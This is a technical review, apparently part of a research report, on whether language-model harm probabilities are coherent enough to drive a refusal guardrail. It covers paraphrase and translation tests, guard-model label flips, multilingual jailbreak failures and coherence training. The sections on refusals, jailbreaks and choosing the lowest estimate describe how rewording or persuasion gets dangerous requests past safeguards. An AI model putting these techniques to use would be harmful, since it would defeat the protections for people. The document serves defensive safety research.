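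There is some evidence that language models' forecasts are more coherent for unlikely events. Li and colleagues found that Jev's negation errors averaged 0.142 when its answer was near 50% and 0.018 when it was within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. The decline was proportionally smaller in log-odds, from 0.64 to 0.24, and 0.24 still corresponds to a difference of about 27% in the odds. Jev gives probabilities to only two decimal places, and none of its 4,320 yes-or-no answers was below 0.01. Its answers therefore can't distinguish a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-a-million risk, so a test on Jev can't show how coherent a predictor would be at the probabilities that matter for the worst harms.

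Harm is also harder to define than a stock return. Anyone can check whether a return lies between 0 and 1, but people may disagree about whether an answer caused an injury. More complicated questions also seem to reduce coherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two to ten years ahead, given that the company was still listed, the arbitrage profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the basic figure.

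None of the models tested had the training LawZero plans, so their failures are direct evidence only about guardrails adapted from existing language models.

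## Tests that change the wording, language or framing and keep the meaning

Most coherence tests on language models compare probabilities for different but related events. A simpler test is to describe one event in several ways and check whether the model's answer changes. Researchers have run versions of this test on models' confidence in facts, safety classifiers' scores and chatbots' refusals. Testing harm estimates and trained refusals on the same rewordings should show whether the estimates are steadier.

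### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

If a paraphrase changes the claim, the probability should change too, and a correct answer can look inconsistent. Tests often need thousands of pairs, and researchers usually check the paraphrases with software. Some use a second model to test whether each sentence implies the other, while others ask a language model directly whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

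Translation can also change a request's meaning. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a collection of 315 risky requests in ten languages. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations and found notable problems or worse in 11% of them, although the collection's makers had described it as natively translated. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and a predictor would be right to give the second request a lower harm estimate.

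Even an accurate translation can change what a reader learns about the person asking. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests on which models behaved very differently across languages, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Five of those 12 sounded different in the other language, for instance less threatening or more formal. If tone is evidence of intent, a coherent harm estimate may change slightly in such cases.

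Testers can also mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in each language, using both the official wording and a paraphrase. GPT-3.5's score on economic questions shifted by 2.125 points between languages with the official wording, but by only 0.031 points, in the opposite direction, with the paraphrase. Other differences between languages remained after the rewording. Anyone comparing French and English harm estimates would therefore need several phrasings in each language.

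### Confidence in facts

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families on true statements, such as that Victor Hugo was born in France, and on false versions that named another country. A language model wrote ten paraphrases of each statement, and the researchers kept the ones that passed an automatic test of entailment in both directions, about eight per statement. Their most reliable measure of confidence was a trained probe, a small network that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true.

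The probe separated true statements from false ones about equally well across paraphrases, but its scores for some individual facts varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across paraphrases was close to zero for many facts but reached 0.5 for some. Overall accuracy can stay about the same despite this variation because a rewording may raise some scores and lower others.

Mahaut and colleagues also translated the statements into French and Polish with commercial software, and found almost no errors in a sample of 100 they checked by hand. In the larger models, the scores for the same facts in two languages had rank correlations above 0.7. But the levels of the scores differed significantly. A predictor could rank every danger in the same order in French and English but give all the French versions twice the odds, so a danger could pass a fixed threshold in French and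 not in English.

*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared human and machine translations of a truthfulness test. Models' total scores were almost identical on the two versions, but about 100 answers in each experiment received different labels. Synonyms often caused the change, and they were as likely to make an answer worse as better.

Older models were far less consistent. Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *The Queen of England is not England's Queen*, asked models to complete sentences such as "The capital of Malta is", then fed the answer back to see whether the model returned to Malta. A model succeeded if it did, even if its first answer was wrong. Across wordings from an existing collection of paraphrases, T5-base's success rate ranged from 6.5% to 31.7%. When the researchers added a paragraph that stated the fact, its average success rate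 on the standard wording rose from 9.7% to 49.9%. Much of the inconsistency seems to have come from failures to recall facts rather than failures to understand the sentence.

Newer models also do worse on unusual text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with downloadable weights on true and false statements altered with typos, stray punctuation, odd word order and machine translation. They measured how well each model told true statements from false ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements, but its scores fell as the statements became less like ordinary text.

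The decline was steepest when Haller and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was true and read off the probability of "true", which is the measure closest to a predictor's output. They also trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline can't be explained by probes having seen only clean text. The decline fits the earlier concern about amortized inference on unfamiliar questions.

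One of the alterations in the study by Haller and colleagues is the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, which few people use. They acknowledge that natural paraphrases are a better test, but say that software has difficulty producing paraphrases that reliably keep the meaning. Their results are stronger evidence about strange inputs than about ordinary rewording.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that confidence was much more stable when they reworded the instructions but not the question, for example changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o, which they also used to check that the resulting answers meant the same thing. When models stated their confidence in writing, the average standard deviation across instructions was 0.01 on one set of questions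 and 0.02 on another. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would need much smaller variation.

Most of these measures also barely changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. One of them uses only the question, so the answer can't affect it. A predictor that gave every request a harm estimate of 0.5% would pass any test of paraphrase invariance but be useless. Testers therefore also need to include changes that should alter the estimate.

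Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, first adds up the probabilities a model gives to phrases with the same meaning. In his illustration, a model gives "urgent review" 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%, then 20% and 40% after a rewording. The favoured phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case stays at 60%. A correction fitted on other examples then turns such totals into estimates of the posterior.

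Dixon tested two small OpenAI models on simulated cases with a posterior he could calculate exactly. He therefore knew the right answer before and after each change, which gave him a better check on equivalence than most studies have. Across 24 cases, the estimates stayed within a preset margin after paraphrasing 93.8% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions, without changing the content, lowered those figures to 70.8% and 81.3%. Designers can't control the order in which a user presents a request, even if they fix the order of their own prompt.

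The estimates also moved in the correct direction when Dixon replaced a piece of evidence with a contradictory one, in 95.8% of trials for one model and all trials for the other. Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence moved them only slightly, whereas the stray remarks in the stock forecasts had a larger effect. These results are encouraging for a calibrated probability, though the sample is small and doesn't cover very small risks.

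The result can also depend on how much the wording changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers and then put phrases such as "Simply put" in front of the answers. On new questions, the probes still scored 0.926, where 1 is perfect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) made larger changes, replacing words, restructuring questions, or translating them into another language and back. Its honesty probes' scores fell from almost perfect to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing.

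The two papers measured different things, so paraphrasing may not explain the whole gap. But they illustrate a trade-off. Adding "Simply put" almost certainly keeps the meaning but hardly tests the model, while a thorough rewrite tests it harder but is more likely to change the meaning by accident.

### Safety classifiers and model judges

A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and developers use it to filter a chatbot's responses. Like LawZero's guardrail, it produces a score and compares it with a threshold, but the score is the probability of a label rather than the probability that somebody will be hurt.

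Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on responses to prompts from a collection about toxic language. They grouped the responses by the guard model's score for the original wording. A response was confidently unsafe if the model gave it at most a 25% chance of being safe, and confidently safe if the model gave it at least a 75% chance. The table shows the share of responses with at least one paraphrase that received the opposite label.

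| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard v3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard v3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips among ambiguous responses are unsurprising, since a small change can push a middling score across the threshold. Flips from confidently unsafe to safe are more worrying, because they can let harmful text through. Confidently safe responses almost never flipped.

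A response counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of flipping the label, 57% of responses with eight paraphrases would flip at least once. The confidently unsafe group was also probably small, because its rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. Some responses in that group may have been harmless ones that the guard model misjudged at first.

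The check on meaning was also weak. The same small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the paraphrases and classified them as equivalent or not. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning to be equivalent. That figure probably understates its accuracy on the paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the pairs in the standard set were equivalent. If 80% of the generated paraphrases kept the original meaning, the same error rates would imply that about 96% of the accepted ones did. This assumes that the model detects small changes in meaning as easily as obvious ones, which is optimistic.

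Some of the published paraphrases don't seem to keep exactly the same meaning. LLaMA Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a 21% chance of being safe and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a 90% chance, but the second sentence allows authorized people in. In another example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% chance of being safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. These sentences aren't exact synonyms either, but both are harmless refusals, so the 41% score is wrong either way. The true rate of inconsistency is probably lower than the table suggests but still too high for a filter that has to stop rare, serious harms.

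Pinneri and Louizos reworded responses rather than users' requests, so their results apply most directly to a guardrail that checks a drafted answer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) also tested safety judges on text in different styles, and it counted missed harms separately from false alarms. The separate counts matter because a change of style could increase one error and reduce the other, leaving overall accuracy the same.

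Most evidence on languages comes from general-purpose judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Fu and Liu gave judges the same correct answers in different languages, so every verdict should have been favourable. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives their average as about 0.3. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports values from 0.20 to 0.55 for one judge on six datasets.

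These kappa values can't be converted directly into a share of decisions that flip, because kappa can be low even when judges mostly agree, if nearly all the verdicts are the same. The judges were also grading general answers, not estimating harm. For harm, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe labels with human labels on 300 responses in ten languages and found 93% to 97% agreement. This is only partly reassuring, because most chatbot responses in their study were safe, and a plain refusal is easy to label in any language.

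### Refusals across languages

Translation, rewording and role-play can all change a trained refusal. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of translation on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, with ten responses to each request. Between 2.3% and 28.1% of the responses were unsafe, depending on the configuration.

Earlier studies found that refusals fail most often in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese. That was true of many GPT configurations, but 22 of the 61 failed most often in English. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages and found signs of this in only 2.2% of its responses.

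Poor translations explained some extreme cases but only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a particular request was to refuse in a particular language. Models were also less consistent in languages with little training text, where the same request was more likely to get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. This study is good evidence that refusals depend on language, but it didn't collect harm estimates, so it doesn't show whether the same models would have given steadier ones.

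### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

A chatbot might answer a dangerous request because it failed to recognise the danger, or because it recognised it but didn't refuse. Harm estimates would have a clear advantage in the second case. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference inside language models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

The online summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes a study of each model's internal activity at two points in the prompt. At the last word of a request, the activity clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the full prompt, after the marker that closes the user's turn, the activity clustered by whether the model would refuse.

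The researchers then calculated the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests at the first point, and added it to the activity for a harmless request. When they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the corresponding signal for refusal instead, the model generally still answered "No". Refusal and the judgment of harm therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

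The refusal signal was generally low across jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them, so those jailbreaks acted mainly on refusal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. On prompts that used persuasion, the detector was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. They conclude that a model's internal judgment of harm is more robust than its decision to refuse.

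This is the most direct evidence that judging harm could be steadier than refusing, and later work supports the distinction between the two. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal signals separate in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and that the same structure appears in five model families. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) offers a way to locate the separation more precisely by measuring the evidence for refusal just before and after each network component acts.

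However, *HARC* reports that jailbreaks can suppress both the harmfulness and refusal signals before the model starts to reply. Zhao and colleagues' detector still got a quarter of the persuasion prompts wrong. They also found that the harmfulness signal varied more between kinds of harm than the refusal signal did, so a detector developed on one kind might miss another.

Jailbreak prompts aren't strict paraphrases either, since they can add text and change the evidence about the user. A good detector should still recognise the underlying request when it stays the same, but that is a looser requirement than giving two equivalent descriptions the same probability. The internal signal also only sorts requests into harmful and harmless, which it could do reliably without helping to distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 1.5% risk.

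### Whether probabilities vary less than refusals

None of these studies compares a model's harm probabilities with its refusals on the same set of verified paraphrases, and their figures can't substitute for that comparison. Dixon counted estimates that stayed within a margin, Pinneri and Louizos counted responses with at least one flip, and Zhang and colleagues counted unsafe responses in each language. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

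A fair test would give one model each request in several wordings that people had checked for the same meaning, and record both its refusals and its harm estimates. The testers would then set the guardrail's harm threshold so that it blocked the same share of requests as the model refused. Otherwise, a guardrail could look consistent because it blocked almost nothing. For each method, the testers could count the requests whose decision changed with the wording, with separate counts for harmful and harmless requests.

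Until somebody runs such a test, the evidence favours a limited claim. A model sometimes still recognises a request as harmful after a change in wording, language or framing stops it from refusing, so a guardrail that used this recognition could catch requests that a trained refusal misses. But guard models already score harm and apply a threshold, and rewording still flips many of their decisions. Using a harm score instead of a refusal therefore doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording unless the score stays stable across paraphrases.

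## Experiments that train or adjust estimates toward coherence

Researchers have tried to make models' probabilities more coherent by training the models with a penalty for inconsistency and by correcting their estimates afterwards. They have tested these methods on forecasts and simple facts, not on harm estimates.

### Inconsistency as a loss

Penalizing inconsistency requires a measure of how far a set of probabilities is from being coherent. *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (Richardson, 2022) defines such a measure for any collection of probabilistic beliefs, including contradictory ones.

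A probabilistic dependency graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables, such as whether somebody suffers a serious injury. Each arrow carries a belief, which gives the probabilities of one variable's values for each value of another, and a confidence in that belief, β. An arrow with no starting variable carries unconditional probabilities. Arrows can carry conflicting beliefs about the same variable.

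For any probability distribution μ over all the variables, Richardson adds up its distance from each belief:

Inc(μ) = Σ β_L × (average over x of D(μ(Y|x) ‖ p_L(Y|x))).

Here p_L is the belief on arrow L, which runs from X to Y, and μ determines how often each value x occurs. D is the relative entropy, which is the extra code length per case when outcomes from μ are described with a code designed for p_L. The inconsistency of the graph is the smallest total over all μ, and it is zero if some distribution agrees with every belief.

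Richardson's simplest case is a person whose two friends give different probabilities for the same event. The estimates for A (0.4%) and A' (1.5%) conflict in this way. With a confidence of 1 in each, their inconsistency is 0.0035, the same as Paleka and colleagues' logarithmic score. The distribution that fits the two estimates best gives a serious injury a probability of 0.78%. Adding B's estimate of 0.8% for any injury doesn't increase the inconsistency, because 0.78% is already below 0.8%.

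A guardrail with a 1% threshold would release the answer at 0.78%. But if the designers have three times as much confidence in A' as in A, the compromise rises to 1.08% and the guardrail blocks the answer. Minimizing inconsistency makes the estimates agree, but the value they agree on depends on how much the designers trust each one.

Richardson also proves that many standard losses are special cases of this measure. For example, treating the training data as a belief held with infinite confidence gives the usual prediction loss, apart from a constant. A single loss can therefore penalize both disagreement with the data and disagreement among the predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues similarly want LawZero's training loss to penalize explanations whose stated probabilities contradict one another.

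*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a training penalty for incoherent probabilities that can be calculated without knowing the right answers. A program first generates events with known logical relations, such as combinations of rain in Boston and rain in New York. The language model gives each event a probability, and the program calculates the arbitrage profit a bettor could make from those probabilities. This profit is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. To cover paraphrases, the program describes the same event in several ways, so giving those descriptions different probabilities adds to the penalty. A second model could search for the problems on which the first is least coherent. Andrews doesn't report a training experiment.

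This penalty would need changing for rare harms, because arbitrage profit stays small even when two small probabilities differ by a large ratio. If the network outputs log-odds, a small change in that output moves a probability of 0.4% only about 1/63 as much as it moves one of 50%, so the training signal is also correspondingly weaker. A penalty on differences in log-odds would avoid both problems.

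### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a reason to think that more ordinary training won't make a language model's answers independent of wording. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of text and disagree about a claim. The one who asserts it writes formally 60% of the time, and the one who denies it, 40%. A model that predicts their text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 60% in a formal context and 40% in an informal one. Training on more of their text won't close this gap, because both figures are correct predictions about the authors. But when a user chooses how to phrase a question, the style is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

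LawZero's contextualization should reduce this problem by separating claims from the people who make them. Dragonevskiy instead added a penalty to the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The penalty was the profit a bettor could guarantee from inconsistencies between a claim and its denial, and between a Russian yes-or-no version and an English true-or-false version of the same claim. A control model was trained on the same batches, but only to answer factual questions.

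In the first experiment, the median profit on negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 in the control. But in two of the four runs, the model became coherent by giving probabilities that did not track the truth. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. The model either gave every claim a probability of 50% or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

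Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, which penalized the squared error on claims with known answers, and ran the experiment ten times. A later control kept the calibration term but removed the bets to separate their effects.

| Version of the model | Median profit on negations | Mean profit across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Trained on facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
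| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration and bets | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The calibration term accounts for some of the improvement on negations, since it teaches the model the right answer to both a claim and its denial. It didn't help across formats, so the improvement there came from the bets. Coherence didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. The model trained with bets answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, versus 83.2% for the model trained only on facts. On questions requiring a chain of comparisons, the figures were 91.4% and 94.0%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Of the ten runs with bets, one clearly went wrong and another narrowly missed the stability standard that Dragonevskiy set in advance.

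The remaining profit of 0.041 across formats corresponds to an average gap of about eight percentage points. The questions were about facts rather than rare events, so harm estimates might differ by much less. But a 1% threshold would require far more precision than this training achieved on simple facts.

Results with other models were similar but less stable. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the bets almost eliminated the profit on negations and cut the profit across formats from 0.059 to 0.030. One of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts, but four more runs with different penalty weights did not collapse. In Phi-3.5-mini, from a different family, the profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% in the control.

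In these experiments, the program knew which claims were related. To test whether a bettor could find the relations itself, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to choose among four genuine bets and four decoys that paired unrelated claims. The network saw only the probabilities and surface features, such as shared words. It learned to put 75% of its money on genuine bets, up from about 50%, and the language model trained against it became about as coherent as in the earlier experiments. The experiment used only sentences built from templates, but a similar bettor might eventually search ordinary text for unlisted contradictions.

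### Training for accurate forecasts

Training for accuracy alone might also improve coherence, since the right probabilities are coherent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model named an answer and gave its probability. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and how well the probability matched the outcome. They also used 2,000 yes-or-no questions. No part of the reward compared answers to related questions.

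Chandak and colleagues then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks on the model. The average violation, measured by the logarithmic score, fell by 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. Violations of paraphrase invariance fell by 33% and violations of the entailment rule by 67%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%. A second measure of inconsistency fell by only 4% overall. The paper's main text gives larger overall improvements (44% and 19%), but these don't match its detailed results.

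Negation violations rose, so better forecasts do not necessarily satisfy every rule. One possible cause is that, on the open-ended questions, the model is rewarded for naming the most likely answer and is never asked for the probability that a particular answer is wrong. Even after the improvement, the average paraphrase score was 0.020, the score a model would get if it gave 43% to one wording and 57% to the other.

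### Correcting estimates after the fact

Projection makes estimates coherent without training by replacing them with the nearest coherent set, usually the one with the smallest total squared change. For the three queries, projection moves the estimates for A (0.4%), A' (1.5%) and B (0.8%) all to 0.9%.

Projection always reduces the total squared error of a set of incoherent estimates, but it can make individual estimates worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so projection moves both estimates to 45%. If the right probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first estimate was correct before projection and is 5 percentage points too high after it.

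Forcing two paraphrases to agree can also reduce the number of correct yes-or-no answers. Suppose a claim is true, and a model gives it 60% in one wording and 30% in another. Only the first answer is on the correct side of 50%. Projection moves both to 45%, so both are wrong, even though the total squared error falls from 0.65 to 0.605. When two answers fall on opposite sides of 50%, averaging moves both to the side of the more confident one, so accuracy improves only if the more confident answer is usually right.

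When Dragonevskiy applied projection to the untrained Qwen model, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of claims and denials, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when projection forced different versions of the same claim to agree. With harm estimates, projection could reverse the only correct decision. If the right estimate for A' is 1.5%, a guardrail with a 1% threshold correctly blocks the answer, but releases it once projection lowers the estimate to 0.9%.

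A second model can reconcile the estimates better than projection if it can identify which ones have the best support. For each original question, Yuan and colleagues used a model to write related ones, including its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly general events. A different model, GPT-5.1, had access to news searches and answered each question separately, giving a probability estimate and written reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then used the whole group of estimates and reasons to produce new probabilities. Its training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency, and staying close to the original estimates.

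They tested the method on 1,587 forecasting questions newer than the smaller model. The table compares it with several other methods. Negative numbers are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts. Errors in sums are cases where the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives, such as a claim and its denial, don't add up to 1.

| Method | Brier score | Errors in sums | Entailment violations |
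|---|---|---|---|
| Trained second model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Same, without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Same, without the written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Same, with ten answers to one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, given the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The written reasons produced most of the gain in accuracy. The consistency penalty produced much of the gain in coherence, but removing it barely changed accuracy. The model was nearly as accurate when it read ten answers to the same question, so it may have gained accuracy mainly by weighing several lines of reasoning rather than by resolving contradictions between related forecasts.

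GPT-5.1 produced perfectly coherent probabilities when the prompt listed the rules, but they were less accurate than its original ones. The prompt told the model to use its judgment and avoid making arbitrary adjustments, but didn't include the reasons for its original estimates. A guardrail that reconciles harm estimates should therefore pass on the reasoning behind each estimate as well as the number. This would be easier with LawZero's slower mode, which states its explanations, than with a single fast pass.

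### Whether trained coherence carries over

A guardrail would need coherent estimates for queries outside its training data. Researchers disagree over whether the improvements so far reflect a general ability to relate claims or only consistent estimates for familiar sentence patterns.

Dragonevskiy tested this by training on sentences with the Russian for "it is not the case that" and testing on the Russian for "it is false that", which the model had not seen in training. The weights of the original Qwen model trained with bets had been lost, so the direct test used Phi-3.5-mini. On the new negation, the profit was 0.0052 for the model trained with bets and 0.126 for the control, so most of the improvement carried over. On the familiar negation, however, the trained model's profit was only 0.000008. A profit of 0.0052 means that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to a total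 about one percentage point away from 1. That error is small for most purposes, but it is as large as the threshold in the three-query example.

The results for untrained logical relations were mixed. Training on pairs of claims made the model more coherent about chains of three, such as "X is higher than Y, Y is higher than Z, so X is higher than Z", although Dragonevskiy had expected no improvement. The average profit on these chains fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015 afterwards, and coherence improved in all ten runs. In the earlier experiment without the calibration term, the profit on "A and B" statements barely changed, from 0.070 before training to 0.069 afterwards. Training only on facts raised it to 0.118, so the bets seem to have prevented a loss of coherence without improving on the original model.

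Dragonevskiy suggests that coherence carries over between claims that share vocabulary. A model that learns to handle "higher than" consistently in pairs of claims may also handle it better in chains of claims. If so, training on many sentences about injuries might improve other inferences about injuries but do little for questions about financial fraud or cyberattacks.

Other studies give some support to the more optimistic view. Chandak and colleagues' model obeyed the entailment rule better without any direct training on it, but it also made more negation errors, so such gains don't extend to every rule. Andrews cites work by Qiu and colleagues, who trained language models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions and found improvements on new tasks. Yuan and colleagues' second model remained effective on new questions about sports, economics and elections, but its prompts contained groups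 of related questions like those in training.

There is much less evidence for new languages and subjects. Dragonevskiy's model used the same Russian and English formats in training and testing, and its new claims came from the same templates. A stronger test would involve training a model on paraphrases and negations in two languages, then testing it on entailments in a third, with unfamiliar subjects and risks well below 1%. Memorized patterns could not easily explain good results on such a test.

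### Agreement on a wrong answer

A coherence penalty can make a predictor consistently wrong, because any coherent set of estimates satisfies it, even an inaccurate one. The bettor would have no guaranteed profit against what Dragonevskiy calls a "coherent flat-earther."

One of the two forms of collapse in Dragonevskiy's first experiment would be much harder to detect in a guardrail than the other. If every harm estimate became 50%, the guardrail would block everything, and its designers would soon notice. But if the estimates for one type of attack all became 0.01%, the guardrail would release dangerous answers, and no test of paraphrases, negations or entailments would reveal the error.

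High confidence can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Before any training with bets, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median profit close to zero across the main tests. Dragonevskiy later found that it gave nearly certain answers to almost every type of question, including questions about invented people and objects, where the evidence often didn't justify such confidence. A model that answers yes to everything is automatically consistent across paraphrases but fails the negation rule, which is one reason to report results for each rule separately instead of averaging them.

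Accurate data can prevent collapse, as the calibration term did in most of Dragonevskiy's runs, but the effect would be weak for rare harms because errors in small probabilities add little to the loss. A predictor could lower its estimates for both wordings from a correct 1.5% to 0.4% with almost no increase in the calibration term. Designers would need many recorded outcomes or a score that penalizes such errors more heavily.

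Training on consistency checks could also make those checks less useful for finding errors. In Potash's experiments, a large gap between a direct answer and an average over explanations was a sign that the direct answer was probably inaccurate. Training might close this gap by correcting the direct answer or by moving the average toward the same mistake. Designers could reserve some relations for testing, but they would still need real outcomes to detect an error that all the estimates share.

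## What incoherent estimates do to a refusal threshold

Incoherence changes a guardrail's decision only when it moves an estimate across the threshold. How often that happens depends on how large the errors are relative to the threshold and whether someone can choose among several estimates of the same risk.

### Small errors and small thresholds

An error of 0.2 percentage points (0.002) is about the size of the most coherent model's mean arbitrage profit in the stock-return tests. It hardly matters in a 50% forecast, but it is a fifth of a 1% threshold and twenty times a 0.01% threshold. Adding 0.2 points changes the log-odds by 0.008 at 50%, by 0.18 at 1% and by 3.0 at 0.01%, where it multiplies the odds by 21. Tests of harm estimates therefore need to measure error in log-odds.

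Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimate how often a language model replies harmfully to a particular request, and measure errors by the logarithm of the ratio between two estimates. They found that even innocent rewrites of a request could change this frequency by orders of magnitude. A coherent predictor should reflect these changes when it predicts what the model will write, but not when it estimates whether releasing a finished reply will hurt someone.

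Suppose each wording of the question about harm adds a normally distributed error to the log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical error then multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6. If the true harm probability is 2% and the threshold is 1%, a single query gives an estimate below the threshold about 8% of the time. If the true probability is 10%, this happens less than once in a million queries. Errors of this size therefore mostly affect answers whose risk is already close to the threshold.

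### Choosing the lowest estimate

A request that should be refused is more likely to get through if the user can try several wordings and needs only one to pass. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations below the centre. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that lowers the log-odds by 0.77, so a true probability of 2% is estimated at about 0.94%. The chance that at least one of the ten estimates falls below a 1% threshold is 57%, compared with 8% for a single query.

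Each additional attempt helps the user less than the one before. The lowest of 100 estimates averages about 0.58%, and the lowest of 1,000 about 0.40%. If every error were guaranteed to be no larger than d, the estimates for two wordings could differ by at most 2d, which would limit how much rewording could help. Normally distributed errors have no such limit.

The same thing happens when a buyer wins an auction by overestimating what an item is worth. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models judges whose log-odds contain lasting biases and fresh noise. The highest of N equally good judgments overstates the truth, on average, by the noise's standard deviation times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, and the lowest understates it by the same amount.

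*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that when candidates really differ, the overstatement shrinks by the share of the variation that comes from those differences. For exact paraphrases that share is zero, so the whole gap between the lowest estimate and the average is error. If a user instead changes the request until the answer is less useful for causing harm, part of the drop in the estimate is real.

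The guardrail selects for underestimates even when a user asks only once, because it releases only answers with estimates below the threshold. Among answers with a true harm probability of 2%, those that pass on a single query have estimates averaging about 0.8%. Designers who reviewed only the released answers would see estimates comfortably below the threshold, and would need recorded outcomes to discover that the true risk was more than twice as high.

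Trying many wordings is less effective when the estimates' errors are correlated. If the predictor gets the chemistry in an answer wrong, it will probably do so in every wording, and choosing among them doesn't exploit that shared error. If half of the variance in the errors is shared, the lowest of ten estimates averages 1.17% instead of 0.94%, and the chance that at least one passes falls from 57% to about 35%. If nine-tenths is shared, the average is 1.58%. In some cases, however, the shared error makes all ten estimates too low.

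The standard deviation of 0.5 is an assumption. The test of Jev near 0% and 100% found an average gap of 0.24 in log-odds between a claim and its denial. If the errors are independent, that gap implies a standard deviation of about 0.21. The lowest of ten estimates would then average 1.45%, which is still above the threshold, though the errors could be larger for rarer harms.

The shape of the error distribution matters as much as its width. Normally distributed errors would almost never hide a 10% risk, but a predictor that occasionally fails to detect a danger at all could estimate that risk at 0.1%. An ordinary test could easily miss such failures.

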